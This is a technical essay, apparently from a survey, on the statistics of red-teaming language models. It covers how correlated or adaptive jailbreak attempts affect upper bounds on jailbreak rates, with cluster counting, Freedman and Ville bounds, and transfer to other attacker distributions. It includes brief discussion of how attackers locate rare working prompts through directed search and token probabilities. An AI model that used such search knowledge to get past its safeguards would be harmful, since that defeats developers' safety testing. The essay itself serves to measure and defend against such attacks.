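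Other studies give values across this range. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026), which examines whether models simplify answers for users who mention a disability, reports 0.45 for answers to the same question under different user profiles. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports 0.08 to 0.16 for AI agents' work sessions in the same code repository, depending on the behaviour measured. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median of 0.001 for the difference between two models' results within the subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions.

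The next table applies these values to a red team that uses each template 30 times and needs 2,995 effective trials.

| What the trials share | Measured ρ | Trials needed at 30 per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics template | 0.74 | about 67,300 |
| Question, under different user profiles | 0.45 | about 42,100 |
| Code repository, agent sessions | 0.08 to 0.16 | about 10,100 to 16,500 |
| Code repository, programming tasks | 0.04 | about 6,500 |
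| Exam subject | 0.001 | about 3,100 |

Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. MMLU-Pro categories contain 859 questions on average, and a correlation of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5 for one pair of models.

The measurement closest to red-teaming comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). They produced 45 variants of the written instructions from five real red-team exercises and had an attacking model follow each one, producing 20,812 usable attacks on five open-weight models. On the log-odds scale, the variance between the five sets of instructions was 0.021, compared with 0.046 between kinds of harm and 0.074 between target models. At the overall success rate of about 17%, a variance of 0.021 corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.003. But each set of instructions accounted for more than 4,000 attacks, so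 the design effect is about 13. For a claim about red-team instructions in general, the 20,812 attacks therefore provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones. The real number is probably lower, because the 0.021 leaves out differences that the paper's statistical model attributes to whether the instructions contained examples or definitions of harm.

Judges can also be a shared cause, and asking the same judge ten times removes little of its error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among ten verdicts by the same model on the same answer, so the ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts.

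Qiu also checked whether the design effect predicts the spread of scores. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 when they came from 10. The predicted ratio, based on 15 other questions, was 3.49, and the measured ratio on fresh questions was 3.52. The plain formula predicted only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The test with 100 templates used such a large share of the available templates that its score varied less than the formula assumes.

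In the test with 10 templates, 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 54% of the time. Widening them by the square root of the design effect raised this coverage to 93%. With the same correction, coverage was only 76% for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which is the counterpart of ASR@16. A red team that reports ASR@N therefore can't assume that the usual correction works.

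### Why a variance correction does not settle the tail

The design effect describes variance, and distributions with the same variance can give very different chances of seeing no successes. Suppose there are 680 templates with 30 uses each, a mean success rate of 1 in 1,000 and ρ = 0.2. If about one template in 200 works 20% of the time and the others never work, the chance of no successes is 3.4%. If one template in 5,000 always works and the others work 0.08% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 14 million. Putting the effective number of trials into the binomial formula gives 5% in both cases. For this reason, Kaur calls that substitution a heuristic.

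Both of the true values are below 5%, and this is no accident. Let S be the number of successes in one cluster. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance that S is above zero is at least the square of the mean of S divided by the mean of S². This ratio equals

mp / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r = ρ + (1 − ρ)p is the chance that a second trial succeeds given that the first did. At low rates r is almost equal to ρ, so for clusters of equal size the design effect gives a safe budget for a test without successes, provided the team knows ρ.

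The team has to know ρ for the unsafe model that the test should catch, and that model may differ from those for which ρ has been measured. If one template in 1,000 always works and the others never do, ρ is 1, and the same 680 templates give a clean result 50.6% of the time. The team would then accept an unsafe model about half the time while believing that the probability of this error was 5%.

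A log with no successful jailbreaks doesn't help estimate ρ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual clustered standard error, which sums products of deviations from the mean within each cluster. If every attack failed, every deviation is zero, and so is the standard error.

Logs with some successes are also hard to analyse when they contain few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories instead, but the resulting intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian method that models the clusters performed well. Kaur recommends modelling the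 dependence directly, for example with a Beta distribution for the hidden rate. Such a model can use evidence from earlier tests, but when no attack succeeds, its bound depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

### Counting clusters instead of trials

A red team can avoid estimating ρ by counting clusters. Suppose it draws K templates independently from the tested distribution and uses each one as often as it likes. The first use of a randomly drawn template, on a randomly drawn request, succeeds with probability p. A cluster can be clean only if its first trial fails, so it is clean with probability at most 1 − p. Because the clusters are independent,

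Pr(no success in K clusters) ≤ (1 − p)^K.

The proof makes no assumption about the later trials in a cluster, which may repeat the first one exactly, continue the same conversation or come from an attacker who has read the earlier answers. The bound holds with equality when each template either always works or never does, so it cannot be improved without an assumption about what happens inside clusters.

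To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 in this way, a team needs 2,995 templates, the same as the zero-success budget for independent trials. A test with 680 templates excludes only rates above 0.44%, even if it contains 20,400 trials. If some attacks succeed, the team counts a template as broken when any of its trials succeeded, and uses the exact budgets for independent trials with templates in place of trials. With 7,750 templates, for example, it can still exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000 if up to three are broken.

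Chen gives a version of Sanov's theorem for n independent groups of n exchangeable observations each. It describes how the empirical distributions of the n groups are spread. The probability of a misleading spread shrinks exponentially with the number of groups, n, although there are n² observations. The rate per group is the relative entropy of the misleading spread from the true distribution of hidden values. Chen also notes that a single group, however long, is generally not enough to learn how the hidden values are distributed.

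A trial often shares its template with some trials and its request with others. If a team applies 30 templates to each of 100 requests, it gets 3,000 trials, but at most 30 of them can differ from one another in both template and request. One such set pairs the first template with the first request, the second with the second, and so on. If the team drew its templates and requests independently, these 30 trials are independent. The full test can produce no jailbreaks only if all 30 fail, so the guaranteed 95% upper bound on the jailbreak rate is 9.5%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 trials had been independent.

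Trials that share a technique are not always dependent. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a pool of 67. If a team draws combinations at random and makes a claim only about that pool, the draws are independent even when two of them contain the same technique. For a claim about techniques outside the pool, the 67 techniques are themselves a sample, and combinations that share one belong in the same cluster. GYROval cites work by Abadie and colleagues on the general principle that clustering depends on how the data were sampled, not just on whether they are correlated.

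Timm and colleagues adjust for overlap when they estimate what it costs an attacker to find a jailbreak that works on most requests. If successful combinations use similar techniques, the estimate counts them as fewer than their actual number. The adjustment ignores failed combinations. When no combination succeeded, they use the rule of three, which assumes that the tested combinations are independent. That assumption is reasonable for random draws from their pool, but the resulting bound doesn't cover a wider population of techniques.

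### Trials that form a Markov chain

Within a conversation, neighbouring trials may be strongly linked while distant ones are almost independent. The simplest model of this is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next trial depend only on the current outcome. Let a be the chance of a success after a failure, and b the chance of a failure after a success. In the long run a share p = a/(a + b) of trials succeed, and the correlation between neighbouring trials is λ = 1 − a − b. It follows that a = p(1 − λ). If the first trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n trials is

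(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − λ)]^(n − 1).

At low success rates, the exponent is about p(1 − λ), compared with p for independent trials, so the number of trials needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 29,947 trials instead of 2,995. Successes in this chain come in runs of about ten, so the team has about a tenth as many separate chances to see one.

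The correlation between trials k steps apart is λ^k, which soon becomes negligible, unlike the correlation between uses of a single template, which never fades. This decay keeps the exponent positive. A variance correction would again give a different budget, about 56,900 trials in this example, because the variance of the success count grows by a factor of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), or 19.

Donsker and Varadhan developed the general theory of such exponents in the 1970s. Write Π(i, j) for the chance of moving from outcome i to outcome j. As Burenev and colleagues explain, the exponent for an observed distribution Q is

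I(Q) = max Σ Q(i) ln[u(i) / (uΠ)(i)],

where the maximum runs over all sets of positive weights u, and (uΠ)(i) is the sum of u(j)Π(j, i) over all outcomes j. If the trials are independent, every row of Π is the same distribution P. The best weights are then u = Q, and the formula becomes the relative entropy D(Q||P) of Sanov's theorem. For a log that contains only failures, the expression approaches its largest value as the weight on success goes to zero. The result is −ln(1 − a), the exponent found above.

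These exponents describe very long sequences. For bounds at a finite number of trials, *Sampling from Binary Quadratic Distributions via Stochastic Localization* (2025) quotes a Chernoff bound for Markov chains that it also credits to Gillman and to Lezaud, who both published in 1998. It applies to reversible chains, which look the same when run backwards in time. The chance that the number of successes differs from np by at least ε is at most

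C × exp(−ε²γ/(cn)),

where c is a constant, C depends on n, γ and the starting point, and γ is the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the chain forgets its current state. For the two-state chain with positive λ, the gap is 1 − λ, so this bound contains the same factor as the exact calculation. *Chernoff-Hoeffding Bounds for Markov Chains* (2012) extends such bounds to irreversible chains. A chat service that moves from normal operation to a warning, then to a block and back to normal would be an example.

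As quoted, the bound is of little use for rare jailbreaks. If n trials produce no jailbreaks, the observed count is ε = np below the expected count, so the exponent per trial is proportional to p² instead of p. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, this raises the number of trials needed by a factor of about a thousand, ignoring constants.

Under the chain with λ = 0.9, a conversation of 100 trials gives as much evidence as about 11 independent trials, so a team needs 275 clean conversations to exclude a jailbreak rate of 1 in 1,000. Cluster counting, which assumes nothing about what happens inside a conversation, requires 2,995 clean conversations.

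## The theory for attackers who adapt to earlier answers

Cluster counting treats everything an attacker does in one conversation as a single trial, so the resulting bound is safe but weak. If ten red-teamers each make hundreds of attempts, learning from every answer, and none succeeds, the ten clusters exclude only rates above 26%. Using the individual attempts as evidence requires a theory that allows for an adaptive attacker, who chooses each attempt based on earlier answers.

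The theory uses the conditional success probability, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds given everything that has happened so far. This probability is the same in every round when the attempts are independent draws from one source. With an adaptive attacker, it changes from round to round and is itself random, because a different answer in round 3 would have led to a different attack in round 4.

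### An adversary who picks the distribution

*Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game between a tester and an adversary. The adversary holds one of two sets of probability distributions, A or B. Before each round, the adversary looks at all earlier outcomes and picks any distribution in its set, and the tester then sees one outcome drawn from that distribution. After n rounds, the tester must say which set the adversary holds. The tester has to keep the chance of answering B when the truth is A below a fixed level. Within that limit, the tester wants the chance of answering A when the truth is B to shrink as fast as possible as n grows, whatever the adversary does.

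If A contains only the distribution a and B contains only b, the rounds are i.i.d., and the best exponent is D(a||b) by the Chernoff–Stein lemma. Brandão and colleagues prove an adversarial version, in which the best exponent is the smallest D(a||b) over all a in A and b in B, provided that both sets are convex and include their boundaries and that this minimum is finite. An adversary who ignored the outcomes and used the pair that attains this minimum in every round would do just as well, so adapting does not lower the exponent.

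An example with coins shows why the sets must be convex. Let A contain every coin with a heads probability of at most 1/3, and B every coin with a heads probability of at least 2/3. Both sets are convex and their closest pair is 1/3 and 2/3, so the exponent is kl(1/3||2/3) = 0.231 nats however the adversary switches coins. Now let A contain only two coins, with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and let B contain only a fair coin. The relative entropy between either biased coin and the fair one is 0.057 nats, so a tester who could keep tossing the same coin would eventually identify it. But the adversary can pick one of the two biased coins with equal probability before every toss. Each toss then has a 1/2 chance of heads, independently of earlier tosses, so no test can distinguish the results from those of the fair coin.

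The proof uses a running product. Let a* and b* be the closest pair and D their relative entropy. After each outcome y, the tester multiplies the product by a*(y)/b*(y), and at the end names A if the product is at least e^(n(D − ε)) for some small ε. Suppose the truth is B and the adversary has just picked some b. The mean of the next factor is

Σ b(y) a*(y)/b*(y),

and this is at most 1. To see why, move a little way from b* towards b. Because B is convex, the mixture (1 − λ)b* + λb still belongs to B, so its relative entropy from a* cannot be smaller than D. The derivative of that relative entropy at λ = 0 is therefore not negative, and it equals 1 minus the sum above.

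The expected next value of the product is therefore no higher than its current value, whatever has happened so far, which makes the product a supermartingale. It starts at 1, so its mean after n rounds is at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it reaches e^(n(D − ε)) with probability at most e^(−n(D − ε)). If the truth is A, the logarithm of each factor has a conditional mean of at least D, and the fluctuations around these means average out, so the tester names A with probability tending to 1.

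*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester decide when to stop, and measures each error exponent per expected round. With a fixed number of rounds, the tester can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A sequential tester can achieve the smallest D(a||b) as the exponent for one error and the smallest D(b||a) for the other at the same time. The test keeps two running products, one for each closest pair, and stops when either crosses its threshold. The theorem requires that every outcome possible under one distribution be possible under all the others, so it does not cover a success rate of exactly zero.

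Sequential testing saves many trials even when the rate is constant. A fixed-size test needs about 31,400 trials to distinguish a rate of 1 in 2,000 from a rate of 1 in 1,000 with both error probabilities at 5%. A sequential probability ratio test needs roughly 18,000 on average if the lower rate is true and 16,000 if the higher rate is true.

### When every attempt has some chance

In a red-team test, A can be the set of success probabilities at or below x, and B the set of those at or above p, with x below p. Both sets are intervals and therefore convex. The closest pair is x and p, so the exponent is kl(x||p), the same as for independent trials.

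For a test without successes, the result follows in one line. The chance of n failures is the chance that the first attempt fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. If every conditional success probability is at least p, each of these factors is at most 1 − p, and

Pr(no success in n rounds) ≤ (1 − p)^n.

The argument does not require independence. The exact budgets for tests that allow some successes also hold, because an attacker whose chance of success never falls below p succeeds at least as often as independent trials at rate p would. Under this premise, 2,995 failed rounds rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 for an adaptive attacker, just as they do for i.i.d. draws.

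The premise is strong, and an attacker who gets stuck on a bad idea violates it, as does a team that uses a single template throughout. Suppose 1% of ideas always break the model, the rest never do, and the attacker draws one idea at random and keeps rewording it. The first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If it fails, the idea is a bad one, and the conditional probability of success is zero on every later attempt.

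Measurements show that an attacker's chance of success depends on its earlier attempts. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more probable in later attempts. In each of 24 iterations, the model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that most resembled an earlier failure. The attacks also grew more alike. Against an unchanging target, the variety among attacks on the same request fell to about half its starting level within 12 iterations.

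This attacker learns by comparing the 16 attacks on a request. If all 16 fail, it learns nothing from the comparison, and the program skips the update when fewer than 64 attacks provide any information. Against a model that resisted every attack, the attacker would therefore never change, and a long adaptive test would consist of repeated draws from the untrained attacker. Other attackers may change their prompts without improving their chances. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that, in an attack that rewrites a request over several steps, the later steps helped no more than repeating the first one.

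### What holds without the premise

A weaker statement holds for every attacker. Let q_t be the conditional success probability in round t. Start a running product at 1, multiply it by e^(q_t) after each failure, and set it to zero after a success. The next factor has a mean of (1 − q_t)e^(q_t), which is never above 1, so the product is a supermartingale. If all n rounds fail, its value is e^(q_1 + … + q_n), and Markov's inequality gives

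Pr(no success, and q_1 + … + q_n ≥ ln(1/δ)) ≤ δ.

The red team doesn't know the individual q_t and does not need to. With δ = 0.05, it can declare after a clean test that their sum is below 2.996. After 2,996 rounds, their average is then below 1 in 1,000. (Replacing e^(q_t) by 1/(1 − q_t) gives a slightly sharper bound and saves one round.)

Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, proved the general principle that a small number of successes is exponentially unlikely to occur together with a large sum of conditional probabilities. For k successes, choose a number c above 1, multiply the running product by e^((1 − 1/c)q_t) in every round, and divide it by c after each success. This is again a supermartingale. With the best choice of c, the chance of at most k successes together with a sum of at least s is no more than

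(s/k)^k × e^(k − s),

for s above k. Setting this equal to δ gives the limit on the sum.

| Successes | Limit on the sum, δ = 0.05 | Adaptive rounds to bound the average at 1 in 1,000 | Independent trials, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2,996 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 5.74 | 5,744 | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 9.43 | 9,433 | about 7,750 |
| 6 | 14.14 | 14,139 | about 11,840 |

Some of the gap between the last two columns exists because the formula is loose, but an attacker can exploit the rest. Suppose a test has 4,740 rounds and permits one success, and the attacker starts with attacks that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If none has worked after 3,740 rounds, the attacker plays one that is certain to work, followed by attacks that cannot work. If one works earlier, the attacker continues at 1 in 1,000 to the end. Either way, the chance of success averages 1 in 1,000 per round, yet the model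 passes 5.6% of the time, more than the 5% allowed. Such strategies need large changes in the conditional probability of success. Freedman (1974), in *The Poisson Approximation for Dependent Events*, shows that the number of successes nearly follows a Poisson distribution if every conditional probability is small and their sum hardly varies. In that case, the exact budgets are nearly right for adaptive attackers too.

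The bound covers only the attacks that the team tried. A team may spend 2,996 rounds rewording three ideas, fail every time, and correctly report an average success rate below 1 in 1,000. That report remains correct even if somebody later thinks of a fourth idea that works nine times in ten. The average can also be low when a single round is dangerous. If one round had a 94% chance of success and the others had none, the team would still see no successes 6% of the time, so seeing none does not rule this out at the 5% level. If the developer repairs the model halfway through the test, the average covers both versions and may not match the success rate of either.

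Adaptation can reduce the number of rounds needed, but only if it raises the attacker's chances against an unsafe model. Suppose that against any model the test should reject, an attacker starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per round and doubles it every 500 rounds. The sum of these chances passes 2.996 after 1,374 rounds, less than half the usual number. To justify using fewer rounds, the team would have to know how fast the attacker learns on unsafe models. Kaur regards the effect of adaptive attacks on the sample size for rare harms as the most important open question about her results.

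### Stopping a test at any time

Red teams look at their results while a test is running and may want to stop early or continue after a disappointing start. If the test was planned for a fixed number of trials, extending it after a successful attack gives the team a second chance to pass. Extending it this way from 2,995 independent trials to 4,740 raises the error probability from 5% to 7.6%.

Supermartingales solve this problem through Jean Ville's 1939 inequality. If a non-negative supermartingale starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes this as Markov's inequality extended from a single time to an infinite horizon. The proof in *SCARCE* (2026) stops the process when it first reaches 1/δ. Stopping cannot raise the mean above 1, so the probability of reaching 1/δ cannot exceed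 δ. If it did, those runs alone would contribute more than δ × 1/δ = 1 to the mean. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) points out that a tester can check such a process as often as desired without correcting for multiple tests.

The process is like the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against a hypothesis, such as "every attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of success", at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. If the gambler multiplies the capital by 20, that is strong evidence against the hypothesis. Statisticians call such a process an e-process. As *CELEUS* (2026) defines it, an e-process starts at 1, never becomes negative, depends only on information available so far, and has a mean of at most 1 under the hypothesis whenever the tester stops. Every non-negative supermartingale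 that starts at 1 is an e-process. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) extends Ville's inequality to all e-processes, including those for hypotheses that contain many distributions.

The running product of Brandão and colleagues is an e-process for red-teaming. To test whether the model's jailbreak rate is below p, the team picks a lower rate x that it considers plausible. It multiplies its capital by (1 − x)/(1 − p) after each failed attack and by x/p after each successful one, and concludes that the rate is below p once the capital reaches 20. For p = 1 in 1,000 and x = 1 in 2,000, each successful attack halves the capital, and the team needs about 1,385 further failed attacks to recover the loss. The next table compares two choices of x with budgets that fix the permitted number of successes in advance.

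| Successes so far | Fixed budget, exact | Stop at any time, x = 1 in 10,000 | Stop at any time, x = 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 | 5,987 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 5,885 | 7,374 |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 11,001 | 10,146 |
| 6 | about 11,840 | 18,675 | 14,305 |

The sequential test needs more rounds in every row, but the team doesn't have to guess beforehand which row will apply. It must still fix x before it starts, because picking the better column afterwards would again give the team two chances to pass. The table assumes that every conditional success probability is at least p under the hypothesis. Freedman's process with c = 2 removes that assumption and needs almost no extra rounds. It bounds the average of the conditional probabilities at 1 in 1,000 after 5,992 rounds without a success, and each success adds about 1,386 rounds.

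Under any stopping rule, a team needs at least 2,995 rounds without a successful attack to pass a model with the same guarantee, because a model with a jailbreak rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through any shorter run without a jailbreak more than 5% of the time. Early stopping saves the most rounds on models that fail. If a team permits no successes and the true rate is 1%, the first success ends the test after 100 rounds on average.

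A confidence sequence applies the same idea to every possible rate at once. The tester runs an e-process for each candidate rate and keeps those whose e-process has never reached 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate remains in the set for the whole test. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, multiply the capital for a candidate rate m by

1 + λ_t(y_t − m)

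in each round, where y_t is the outcome and λ_t is a bet placed before the tester sees it. They state their result for i.i.d. data, but their proof uses only the fact that the conditional mean is the same in every round. An adaptive attacker breaks even that weaker condition, since the quantity to estimate then changes as the test goes on. Freedman's process still gives an upper limit that holds at every round simultaneously: after n rounds and S successes, the average conditional success probability is below (5.99 + 1.39S)/n.

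The team may stop for any reason that doesn't depend on future answers. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which audits how AI models read financial charts, lists an exhausted budget among the valid reasons. It also warns that shuffling the scores does not remove dependence, so they must either satisfy the hypothesis conditionally on the past or come from independent blocks.

### Savings in practice, and what they assume

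Several studies from 2026 measured how much testing sequential stopping saves when evaluating language models, mostly for ability. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tried a Bayesian stopping rule in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten answers per question. The rule removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. *CELEUS* chooses informative questions to evaluate and uses a cheaper model's predictions for the rest. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated questions than competing methods. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) determined which of 395 models ranked in the top three on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of those models were far from the top three, so their tests could end early. With only the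 twenty best models, it needed 31%.

These savings don't carry over to a claim about rare jailbreaks. Pilditch's rule stops testing when the interval for the success rate is narrower than 5 percentage points. For success rates below 1%, the interval must be narrower than 1 percentage point, which is still ten times as wide as a rate of 1 in 1,000. The lowest success rate in the experiment was about 5%, so the experiment did not test the rule below 1%. The rule also uses Bayesian credible intervals, which do not by themselves give the guarantee that Ville's inequality provides.

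Several methods that give such a guarantee use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives loose bounds when the rate is low. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses it to bound the chance that a model gives an invalid answer to a fixed input. The bound holds however long the test runs. With no invalid answers and δ = 0.05, the bound from the published formula falls to 1 in 1,000 after about 3.4 million answers. *CELEUS* uses the inequality to extend its result from a pool of questions to the population it was drawn from. If half of a 5% error budget is assigned to this step, the pool must contain about 2.2 million questions before the added uncertainty falls to 1 in 1,000.

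The methods also differ in what they assume about the data:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chen and Weng | i.i.d. outcomes, as stated |
| Mohandas | Independent answers to the same input |
| *CELEUS* | i.i.d. questions for claims about the population, but not for claims about the pool |
| Pilditch | Exchangeable outcomes within each group, in random order |

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to adaptive testing. They let the tester choose each question based on earlier answers, but assume that the model answers different questions independently, each with a fixed chance of being right. In their experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, assumes only that the conditional mean is constant within each category of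 test. Hait also calculates that, in an idealised case, separate guarantees for J categories require about J times as many trials as one guarantee for their average. None of these six methods allows an attack's success probability to change as the attacker learns.

### Whole campaigns as trials

To make a claim about the attacker's next idea, a red team can go back to counting clusters and treat each campaign as one trial. A campaign is a complete adaptive attack, from the first attempt to success or the end of its budget. For two campaigns to count as independent, Kaur requires the second to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed, and to share no state with the first.

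If K independent campaigns all fail, the zero-success formula limits the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed.

| Campaigns without a success | 95% upper bound on a campaign's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 2,995 failed campaigns, a team could say that an attacker drawn from the same population, with the same budget and access, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the model. This bound covers ideas the attacker has not yet had, as long as such an attacker would think of them within the budget. It is a much stronger claim than the same bound on a single attempt. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a campaign of 100 attempts would succeed 9.5% of the time.

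The two ways of counting nevertheless give about the same limit. Suppose 300 campaigns of 100 attempts each all fail. Freedman's bound limits the sum of the conditional success probabilities over all 30,000 attempts to 2.996, or about 1% per campaign, and counting campaigns also gives about 1%. Freedman's bound holds even if the 300 attackers shared notes throughout, but it covers only the campaigns that took place. If the campaigns are independent, the team can extend the limit to the next one.

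Few teams can run hundreds of campaigns with human experts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests in which participants sought a single strategy that would get a protected model to answer eight harmful requests in detail, for a bounty of up to $35,000. The natural unit to count in such tests is one participant's whole effort, however many queries it takes. Automated attackers can run more campaigns if someone pays for the repetitions. Tava's three experimental conditions each produced 36,864 attack slots from one random seed, so each amounts to one campaign. Even with new seeds, the results would show only how the same program might have done with different random choices, not how a better program would do.

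A few campaigns can still provide substantial evidence if they almost always break unsafe models. Kaur imagines a procedure that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then favours the acceptable hypothesis by a factor of nine. About 4,400 fixed prompts, all failing, would give the same evidence when the two hypotheses are jailbreak rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. If the procedure also breaks 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns favour the acceptable hypothesis by a factor of less than eight. These percentages are illustrative, and a team would have to measure its own. It can estimate the rate for unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but estimating the rate for acceptable models requires a model that it already has reason to consider acceptable.

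## What a tested rate says about attacks from another distribution

A bound on the success rate of campaigns applies only to attackers from the population the red team sampled. Real attackers know other tricks and copy from one another, so their attacks follow a different distribution. Let P be the tested distribution and Q the distribution of real attacks, with success rates p and q. Testing bounds p, and how tightly that bounds q depends on how much Q differs from P.

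### The transfer bound

The chain rule for relative entropy, which showed that prompt categories leave Sanov's exponent unchanged, also connects the two success rates. It splits D(Q||P) into kl(q||p) and two terms that are never negative, so

kl(q||p) ≤ D(Q||P).

The model and the judge must be the same in both settings, so that a given attack has the same chance of success whoever sends it. D(Q||P) then depends only on the attacks. The table shows the highest q that the bound allows when p is 1 in 10,000.

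| Relative entropy of Q from P, in nats | Highest possible q |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 61.5% |
| 7 | 81% |
| 9.2 | 100% |

Relative entropy measures how selective the real attackers are compared with the red team. An attacker who uses only a share s of the tested attacks, in their original proportions, has a relative entropy of ln(1/s). If each attack either always works or never does, the working ones make up 1 in 10,000 of the tested distribution. An attacker who uses only those has a relative entropy of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, which is the minimum needed to be certain of success.

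A small change in the distribution of attacks can greatly increase the success rate. If one category of request grows from 10% to 14.5% of all attacks, the relative entropy D is 0.01 nats. That change can raise the success rate from 0.01% to at most 0.0145%, if every success lies in that category. Attackers who favoured the attacks that work, with the same D, would succeed 0.38% of the time, 38 times as often as the red team. D alone therefore does not determine how much the success rate rises.

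The bound is exact if Q has the same mix of attacks as P among successes and among failures. At 5 nats, this describes a population in which 61.5% of attackers have a working attack. A jailbreak that spreads on a forum produces a similar population, except that the successful attackers all copy one prompt. If that prompt has a probability of one in a million under P, the same success rate requires about 7.8 nats.

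### Blind search and directed search

The simplest way to be selective is to draw N attacks from P and keep the best. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* studies the same procedure for answers, where a model writes N of them and a scoring program picks one. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the relative entropy of the result is at most

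ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 1,000, this is 5.9 nats. With p = 1 in 10,000, the transfer bound allows a success rate of up to about 71%, but the actual chance that at least one of 1,000 independent draws works is 9.5%.

The gap arises because 5.9 nats is the relative entropy for a score that never ties two attacks. An attacker who sees only success or failure keeps a working attack if there is one and any failed attack otherwise. The relative entropy of that selection is kl(0.095||0.0001), or 0.56 nats, and with this value the transfer bound gives exactly 9.5%. With a finer score, such as the length of the model's answer, the other 5.3 nats come from choosing among attacks with the same verdict. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a sharper estimate of the relative entropy that depends on the chosen answer's probability before selection.

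A limit on probability ratios works better here. An attack can be the best of N draws only if it is among them, so the probability that the search selects it is at most N times its probability under P. The success rate therefore cannot exceed Np, which is 10% in the example.

To get near 71%, an attacker needs information about where the working attacks lie. *MC2*, by Shah, She and colleagues, analyses a software-testing version of this problem, in which a tester searches for an input that reaches a chosen line of code. It models the search as a series of questions to an oracle, which might report how close each input came. In the ideal case, each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so fourteen answers would locate a region with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Blind search would take 10,000 draws on average. A plain refusal gives an attacker much less information than one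 of these ideal answers, but partial answers or token probabilities give more than a plain refusal does.

### Why sampling cannot bound the best attack

Suppose one prompt always works and has probability μ under P. Having a 95% chance of finding it takes as many independent trials as excluding a rate of μ with 95% confidence. If μ is one in a million, that is about three million trials, and a test of 3,000 trials misses the prompt 99.7% of the time.

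A cleverer analysis of the log can't remove this difficulty. Suppose model A refuses everything, and model B is identical except that it complies with one particular prompt. Let U be an upper bound on the success rate of the best attack, computed by a rule with error probability δ. On model B the best attack always works, so U falls below 100% with probability at most δ. The two models produce the same log unless the test includes the special prompt, which happens with probability at most nμ. On model A, U therefore falls below 100% with probability at most δ + nμ.

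The number μ can be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens, so under any P at least one of them has a probability below 10^−93. A valid 95% bound on the best attack's success rate must therefore be 100% in at least 95% of tests, even for a model that nobody can jailbreak. The same is true for an adaptive search, because it tries at most n prompts against model A, so there is some prompt it almost never tries.

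*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total probability that the next input produces a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The method computes the bound from the data as testing goes on and lets the tester stop at any time. A bound chosen before the test would have to be 100%, because the failures could be so numerous and individually so rare that a test of any length would miss nearly all of them. The total probability weights each failure by how often it occurs, so a prompt with a probability of 10^−93 barely affects it.

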